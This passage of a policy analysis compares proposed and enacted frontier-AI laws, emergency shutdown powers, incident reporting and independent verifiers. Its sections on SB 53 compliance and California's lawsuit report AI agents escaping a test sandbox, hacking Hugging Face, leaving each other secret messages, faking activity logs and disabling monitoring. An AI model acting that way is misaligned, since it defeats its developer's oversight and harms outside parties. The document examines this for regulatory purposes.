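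The definition of who is covered has a serious drafting problem. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out every newly released model, because a new model had no revenue the year before. The Secretary could correct the definition by rule, but Congress would do better to count the company's total AI revenue.

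### What the government should have to prove

The powers differ on four points that matter most in an emergency:

| Power | Who must prove what | How fast | Use inside the company | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls | The letter set out no test, and Anthropic had to satisfy officials | Same day | Barred foreign staff only | Very little, since the rules exempt widely distributed software |
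| FRONTIER Act | Commerce must show imminent catastrophic risk, at first to its own hearing officer | Same day | Yes | Can stop the developer, but not unconnected people with copies |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce must show near-term catastrophic risk to a judge | As fast as the judge acts | Probably, since it covers a model's use as well as its release | An order against the developer would not remove copies |
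| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security must determine that an incident has happened | Same day, once officials know | Not for unreleased models, on a literal reading | Can shut down the developer's own service |

Unlike ordinary licensing, an emergency power normally puts the burden of proof on the government, so an inconclusive test leaves the model available.

How heavy this burden is depends on what officials have to prove. An order is worth issuing if

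chance that it prevents a catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > cost of the order

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $20 billion and that an order to shut down the model for six weeks would cost its developer and customers $400 million. The order is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above $400 million ÷ $20 billion, or 2 percent. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If officials had to prove to that standard that a catastrophe would happen, they would need evidence of a chance above 50 percent and would lose many cases in which the order made sense.

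Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require proof of a risk. Officials could show that a 2 percent chance of catastrophe probably exists, without showing that the catastrophe would probably happen. But the FRONTIER Act does not specify how large a chance is "material", so one Secretary could treat 2 percent as enough and another could ignore it. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by telling officials to weigh the size of the possible harm, its likelihood and the cost of the shutdown.

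A short order is also less of a burden than a long one, so it should need less evidence. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this logic by requiring a fuller finding after the provisional order. But forty-five days is a long time for the government to act without a judge's approval. A better arrangement might let the Secretary act alone to stop a model for a week or two and require a judge to approve any extension. This would keep most of the FRONTIER Act's speed and most of the protection in Anthropic's draft.

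### Unreleased models and public weights

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of whether these powers go far enough, because it involved an OpenAI model that had not been released. The FRONTIER Act would clearly cover such a model, since an order could restrict development and internal use as well as deployment. It is less clear whether the breach showed a risk of catastrophe on the scale the bill requires. According to Baker Botts, no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused harm close to that scale, but the bill would let officials act on a risk before any harm occurred.

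The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident would cover a model pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, but the bill applies only to technology that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Officials could argue that a test stops being structured once the model has broken out of its controlled environment, and Congress should probably make that explicit in the bill.

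None of these powers is much use after a developer publishes a model's weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. By default it also covers fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the restricted one, so a developer could not escape the order by slightly changing and renaming the model. But it does not bind people unconnected to the developer who already have a copy.

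An order can therefore do the most good just before publication, which is also when officials have the least evidence, because nobody outside the company has used the model. If the government has tested the model by then, as the executive order's voluntary review allows, it has some chance of meeting its burden of proof in time.

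## Statutory duties on developers

Statutory duties apply to every covered developer all the time, without an official having to act first, whereas an emergency order stops one model, and only after officials have noticed the danger. How much the duties improve safety depends on what they require and the penalties for breaching them.

### Disclosure, process and care

A disclosure duty requires a developer to give the public or the government information, such as its test results. A process duty requires it to carry out certain steps, such as running the tests or following its own safety framework. A duty of care requires it to take reasonable precautions against harm, and a court can find that it took too few even if its paperwork is perfect. Legislators can also impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for any harm its model causes, however careful it was.

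Suppose tests show that a model can break into hospital networks, and the developer releases it with weak safeguards. The developer has met a disclosure duty if it published the results honestly, and a process duty if it ran the required tests and its framework allowed the release. Under a duty of care, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have released the model in that condition. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay if the model wrecked a hospital's records, even if the release was reasonable.

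Disclosure duties are the easiest to enforce, because an official can check in minutes whether a document exists. A duty of care is closer to what the public wants from developers, but somebody has to decide what was reasonable, often using inconclusive test results. American states have so far relied on duties to disclose information and follow set procedures.

### SB 53 step by step

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

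A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

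Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

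- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

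The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles who notice a danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

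Under SB 53, a large developer can be liable for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

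None of these duties requires a developer to keep its risks low. The legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the introductory findings, which nobody can enforce.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act drops the original proposal's outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowers its fines.

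New York's RAISE Act is still stronger than California's law in two respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, reports that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules. The office may matter more than the deadline, because it gives New York the beginnings of a specialist supervisor, funded by fees from large developers. California's reports go to a disaster agency that can make few rules under California's law.

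The shorter deadline could also be less strict than it seems. Under Hochul's memo on the deal, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that took a month to decide would still have three days to report it.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, mostly follows the same template. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's yearly outside audits as the main step beyond the other two laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law also has stronger rules on internal whistleblowing.

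| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
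| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

Particle News is the source for Illinois's reporting rules, and Latham & Watkins is the source for its fines and starting dates. None of the three laws lets members of the public sue a developer for breaching its reporting duties.

### SB 1047 and the duty of care

California came close to enacting a duty of care in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid producing one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which many developers read as a guarantee, and Wiener softened the wording that August.

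The bill also contained process duties, which would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors each year and be able to shut a model down. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later breach. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

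OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and eight members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That was a fair criticism, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also focuses on the largest models. It dropped the duty of care, the audits and the larger fines. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new bill as "light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety.

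Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Its reporting duty plausibly would have, because the bill listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a possible safety incident. The developer would still have had to conclude that the episode demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the breach. A former OpenAI employee made a more modest and probably safer claim to Mission Local, that the bill would have sped up state policy by roughly two years.

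The idea has returned in Washington. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require frontier developers to design products that minimize catastrophic risks, according to the blog AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*

Ordinary liability law already contains a duty of care, and SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. People who never used the product may find it harder to recover damages. A court would have to decide whether a developer owes a duty to the victims of a criminal who misused its model, and American judges often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial losses.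 A statute could settle in advance whether developers owe that duty and whether it covers such losses.

### How a broad duty gains content

Critics of "reasonable care" usually object that its meaning is unclear. British workplace law has dealt with much the same problem for half a century. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and to protect other people affected by its business to the same standard.

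The courts had already defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every road in its mines. The court held that it had to weigh the danger at each place against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution may be compulsory even when its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

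The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, then supplies detail through guidance and approved codes of practice for particular dangers. A company that ignores a relevant code can defend itself in court only by showing that it met its duty in some other way. Inspectors add more detail when they order a company to fix a particular machine, and over time "reasonably practicable" has come to mean fairly definite things for scaffolding or asbestos.

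Two other features would be useful for AI. First, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which makes sense when the company has nearly all the evidence. Second, prosecutors do not need to prove an injury, because exposing people to the risk is itself an offense. A near miss can lead to a conviction, which shows other companies what the law requires.

SB 1047 would have spelled out its duty in a similar way. Courts would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with rivals is a weak test because all the leading companies could be careless at the same time.

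The method would still work more slowly for frontier AI than for scaffolding. Britain has more than a million businesses with employees but only a few hundred safety prosecutions a year, so a handful of developers would produce very few court cases. A judgment about a 2026 model might arrive after engineers had stopped using it. Published codes would have to supply most of the duties' content, and the European code of practice is an obvious place to start.

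### How much care a penalty can buy

A duty changes what a developer does only if breaking it costs more than keeping it, or if the developer would have behaved well anyway. The following figures are invented. A developer's models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution is worth

(1% − 0.5%) × $100 billion = $500 million a year

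to society. Any version of it that costs less than $500 million a year is worth buying. A British court might demand a $600 million version as well, since that is not grossly out of proportion to the gain.

The developer's incentive to take the precaution depends on how much it could lose. Suppose it has $20 billion of assets. Victims cannot collect more than that, however much harm it does, so even under full liability the precaution is worth only 0.5 percent of $20 billion to the company, or $100 million a year.

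| What the developer stands to lose | What the precaution saves it each year | Would it pay $50 million? | Would it pay $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full $100 billion | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| Its $20 billion of assets | $100 million | Yes | No |
| A $1 million fine each year that it goes without the precaution | $1 million | No | No |
| A $1 million fine after a catastrophe | $5,000 | No | No |

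A $1 million fine would not make either precaution worthwhile for the developer, even if the state were certain to impose it. Liability works much better, because it gives the developer enough reason to spend $50 million on the cheaper precaution. But the developer would still refuse the $200 million version, which would leave society $300 million a year better off. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worse if victims struggle to prove their case. If they could trace the harm to the model only half the time, the cheaper precaution would save the developer $50 million a year in liability, which is no more than it costs.

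Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer has assets of its own and a reason to inspect the developer, though few insurers would write a $100 billion policy. Another answer is to penalize the missing precaution and not wait for the catastrophe. To make the developer buy the $200 million version, with a 50 percent chance of catching it each year, the fine has to exceed

$200 million ÷ 0.5 = $400 million

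which is 400 times California's limit for one violation.

This calculation understates companies' motives to comply. Developers also fear losing customers, staff and political goodwill, and some of their leaders care about the danger itself. A fine of $1 million may be enough to get a company to publish a document that costs it $200,000 to write. SB 53 mostly requires paperwork, and its penalties are better suited to enforcing that than to enforcing expensive safeguards.

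### Compliance since January 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This coding model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as "confident in our compliance". OpenAI also said that its safety report for the model was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty has become public.

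The Hugging Face breach was a more serious test. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the breach from Hugging Face and OpenAI. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force and would have made little difference, because both use California's definition of an incident.

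*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the incident probably did not meet the definition. Nobody was killed or hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. That kind required the models to have deceived OpenAI, outside a test designed to bring out deception, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third was the hardest to meet.

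Arnold and Llerena's reading of the second condition fits the act's wording better than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The act excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment.

The case for reporting later became stronger, too. In late August, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer. The state official had spoken before that report came out. But someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased, and a company's lawyers could dispute that beyond the 15-day reporting deadline.

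According to Arnold and Llerena, the underlying mistake is that a developer has to report an incident only if it knows how serious the incident was. A report is meant to let others find that out. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report theft of a model or loss of control even if it did no harm, along with unexpected behavior that reveals dangerous abilities or weak security. Developers could send a brief notice first and the details later. The European code is closer to this approach, since it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days whether or not anyone is hurt.

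Other incidents fell outside SB 53. Mission Local lists break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, and a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be the closest match yet to the fourth kind of incident. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported it, because the act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The first anonymized summary is due on January 1, 2027.

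Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She may be too pessimistic about the published documents, since OpenAI and Anthropic have public frameworks. She is right that outsiders cannot tell whether developers are complying with the confidential reporting requirements.

#### California's lawsuit

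Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in September, subpoenaed OpenAI soon afterward, and sued the company on November 16. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws on its first page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

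No court has ruled on the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran dangerous tests under strict control while failing to follow its own policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

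The gap between 27 and 80 is some evidence that voluntary disclosure falls short, although the longer list may include many trivial cases. The higher number came out only after the state's lawyers investigated, and Bonta says OpenAI is still withholding most of the details.

The nuisance claim comes nearest to a duty of care. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so a judge may have to weigh risks against benefits much as the British courts do. If the state wins, the court's order could be more important than the fines. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

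80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Courts have sometimes counted one violation for each customer a company misled, which would make the sum far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models.

#### A challenge to disclosure laws

Disclosure duties are also being challenged in court. xAI has asked a federal court to block a different California law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak, and LawAI notes that companies could raise the same arguments against other transparency laws. SB 53 should be easier to defend on trade secrets because it allows redactions, but companies could still argue that it forces them to speak.

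### Whether published promises are enough

ARI's complaint that the law does not require adequate safety practices is accurate for SB 53. According to a legislative analysis posted by California Compute (2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could comply fully by publishing a framework with very weak safeguards and following it.

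Supporters can reply that SB 53 makes developers' promises enforceable. Before 2026, a company could publish a framework, ignore it and suffer only embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks its framework, and another if it misleads the public about it. Because developers had already made fairly serious promises, the legislature could make those promises binding without working out what good testing looks like. This was a reasonable way to start in 2025, when nobody could have specified the tests.

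A statutory duty on developers to keep their own safety commitments penalizes those who commit to more. If one developer promises to run 20 dangerous-capability tests before each release and runs 19, while another promises to "consider appropriate testing" and runs two, only the first has broken the law. Any competent lawyer will therefore advise a developer to promise less or use vaguer words. Vague wording also makes accusations easier to answer. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could defend itself partly by explaining what its own framework meant.

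A developer can also weaken its commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 was already in force, but it does not forbid a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later, although the transparency report due on the day of release would have to give some account of its assessments. The legislature could close that gap by requiring developers to publish a weaker framework before it takes effect.

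The promises are still useful as evidence. California's suit relies heavily on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, and a jury in a negligence case would want to know why a company had skipped a precaution it had called necessary. SB 53 forces developers to produce more such statements. But companies will write less down if they fear that courts will use their documents against them, so a strong duty of care could make the disclosures worse. SB 1047 dealt with this by making the quality of the safety protocol part of the test for reasonable care, so that a thin document would have counted against the developer.

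Combining a duty to disclose with a duty to take reasonable care looks better than either alone. A statute could keep SB 53's reports, widen its definition of an incident, set minimum contents for the framework and add a duty to take reasonable care, with fines large enough to justify spending on real safeguards. The California legislature passed a version of this, SB 1047, in 2024. Some of the opposition has since weakened, and OpenAI, which fought that bill, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

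## Independent checks on developers

All three designs depend on information that developers hold. A licensing authority relies on tests that the developer's own staff ran, a principles-based regulator has to ask those staff what they did, and a state that sues over a broken duty needs the company's records. California learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents only after the state's lawyers investigated. Somebody outside the company has to examine the evidence, and the question they have to answer matters a good deal.

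### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer met the commitments in its safety framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether those commitments are enough to keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose a framework calls for three tests of hacking ability before each release. A compliance auditor checks the logs to confirm that the results reached whoever approved the release. An adequacy assessor must judge whether the tests would reveal that a model can break into a hospital network, and may need to run a fourth.

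A developer's compliance with its own promises is much easier to judge than the adequacy of those promises, but a developer that promises little will pass a compliance check easily. SB 53 has the same weakness. Assessing adequacy removes the reward for weak promises, but it requires a standard of adequacy and assessors who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them.

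Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check, but the second would apply only to developers in its top tier.

### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complies with its own framework. The auditor must report any material departures from the framework, the developer's reasons for them, and whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

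The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, or IVO, a private body that the government licenses to judge adequacy. To get a license, an IVO would have to submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use to judge developers, explain how it will keep them up to date, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve the plan only if every part was adequate.

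An IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its work covers models used only internally. A developer that refuses could be fined up to $1 million a day. The developer can impose security rules, but they must be narrow. The IVO must describe in its report anything that limited its work.

The IVO must report at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will address any problems, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must report the change within seven days. If the IVO concludes that a model poses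 an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can then consider an emergency order.

The bill leaves a large gap between those last two situations. It makes a developer describe how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, but section 5 does not clearly require the developer to carry them out. A developer could receive a damning report, publish it on time, announce that it will do very little, and keep selling the model as long as the danger was not imminent. The Under Secretary might be able to close the gap by regulation, since the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase may refer only to IVOs. Congress should clarify whether it also covers developers.

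The bill's reporting duty is better than California's. It covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach if the model was above the compute threshold. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which leaves less room for delay than New York's version.

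### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophe

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring $30 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is

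1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so the model passes, and it would still pass if the chance were 2.9 percent. A model that was just as dangerous but brought only $5 billion of benefits would fail. The most commercially successful models could therefore carry the most risk.

The test also applies to the model's total benefits and risks rather than to each precaution. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. Because the model's benefits already outweigh its risks, the developer would not have to buy the safeguard on a literal reading of the test. British workplace law would require it, because its cost is tiny compared with the danger it removes.

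Medicines regulators also weigh benefits against risks, and accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill. But the patient who takes a drug's risks also gets its benefits, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm may never have used the model.

The test is also hard to quantify. An IVO may know a lot about cyberattacks but have no particular ability to forecast a model's economic benefits. It would also have to estimate a very small probability from tests that are often inconclusive. Two honest IVOs could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

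### Who pays, who dismisses, and who is liable

The developer pays the compliance auditor but cannot tie the fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs mostly to the Under Secretary. A developer "retains" its IVO, so presumably the developer chooses and pays it. IVOs would compete for very few clients, and one with three clients could lose a third of its income by displeasing one of them. The bill does not restrict a developer's power to dismiss its IVO and hire a more lenient one.

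There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report truthfully. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories then polluted less.

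Rechecking would be harder for AI, because smoke is easier to measure than catastrophic risk. But the other two changes would be simple. The Under Secretary could assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers, and could require a public explanation before a developer replaces one. There are so few IVOs, though, that random assignment might mean choosing between two.

The bill protects licensed IVOs from nearly all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost $1 billion because an IVO was careless could not recover any of that money from the IVO.

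This protection is generous because a firm with 50 employees cannot insure itself against a $100 billion catastrophe, and few competent people would take the work without it. The main penalty for an IVO is losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the IVO verified turn out not to have been safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That exception rewards frank reports, but it may also encourage IVOs to recommend every precaution they can think of.

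### Other ways to divide the work

The idea of licensing private checkers predates the bill. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark propose that government should set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of making AI safe, and could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons and describes its aim as a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

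Competition could also reward the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark would rely on government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licenses. That could work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for officials to see whose clients crash more often. It would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator has three clients, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a strict regulator has three clients with a 0.5 percent chance each. The chances that they get through five years without a catastrophe are

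lax: 0.98^15 ≈ 74 percent

strict: 0.995^15 ≈ 93 percent

Both would most likely have a perfect record, so officials could not tell them apart. Government would have to inspect the private regulators' methods, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, and would need much of the expertise it hoped to buy.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system. Government would license private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly or deceived the certifier. The protection gives companies a reason to join, and the system would replace slow and unpredictable court cases with technical standards.

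If certification is voluntary and protects developers from lawsuits, the developers who most need checking could stay out. A company with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit, so it gains little from protection. Victims of misuse would also lose their claim against the company most able to pay them, because of a certificate that might be wrong. The FRONTIER Act protects the checker from lawsuits but not the developer, which seems better for victims.

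Under ARI's blueprint, government officials would first judge the framework itself, and private bodies would at most check compliance. People who answer to elected politicians would therefore make the hardest judgment, how much danger is acceptable. But the system could not work until government had enough experts. OpenAI's blueprint also combines audits with government testing, but the tests could not block a release.

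| | Who judges adequacy | Who chooses the checker | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed IVO | The developer | A published report, and referral to the Secretary if the danger is imminent |
| Hadfield and Clark | A licensed private regulator | The developer | The private regulator enforces its own requirements |
| Ball | A licensed certifier | The developer, if it joins | No protection from lawsuits over misuse |
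| ARI | Government | Not applicable | The regulator can enforce federal standards |
| OpenAI | CAISI tests the model | Not applicable | The developer can still release it |

### What CAISI should do

CAISI tests models with companies' consent and has no power over the companies. The June draft of the federal bill would have changed that by putting CAISI in charge of oversight and giving it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget. The July bill instead gave the new Under Secretary the power to license IVOs. A separate bill would establish CAISI in law, and the House Science Committee approved it on June 25, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

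The case for letting CAISI license and enforce is that its staff already know how to test frontier models. The regulator has to judge whether an IVO's methods are adequate, and officials who have never run such a test will struggle to do so. A separate office would have to hire from the same small group of experts and might still refer every difficult question to CAISI.

One objection, as with AISI in Britain, is that companies may share less with a body that can punish them. Another is that a body that both writes the tests and licenses the testers may be slow to admit that its tests are poor.

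Representative Josh Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on November 10, would make developers submit models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. The agency can use classified knowledge of weapons that no independent verification organization has. But it is among the most secretive parts of the government, so the public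 would learn very little about why it had approved or delayed a model.

Keeping CAISI as a tester and giving enforcement to another office looks sensible, as long as that office can use CAISI's technical staff and results. The bigger weakness in the July bill is that it leaves IVOs open to political pressure. The bill is designed to make them independent of the industry, but the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who licenses them, and Commerce shut down Anthropic's models in June without explaining why. A fixed term for the Under Secretary would help, as would requiring published reasons for refusing or revoking a license.

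### The preemption bargain

Developers would accept these checks in exchange for preemption, meaning that federal law would replace state law. They would get a single set of national rules, and supporters of regulation would get audits and enforcement that most states do not have.

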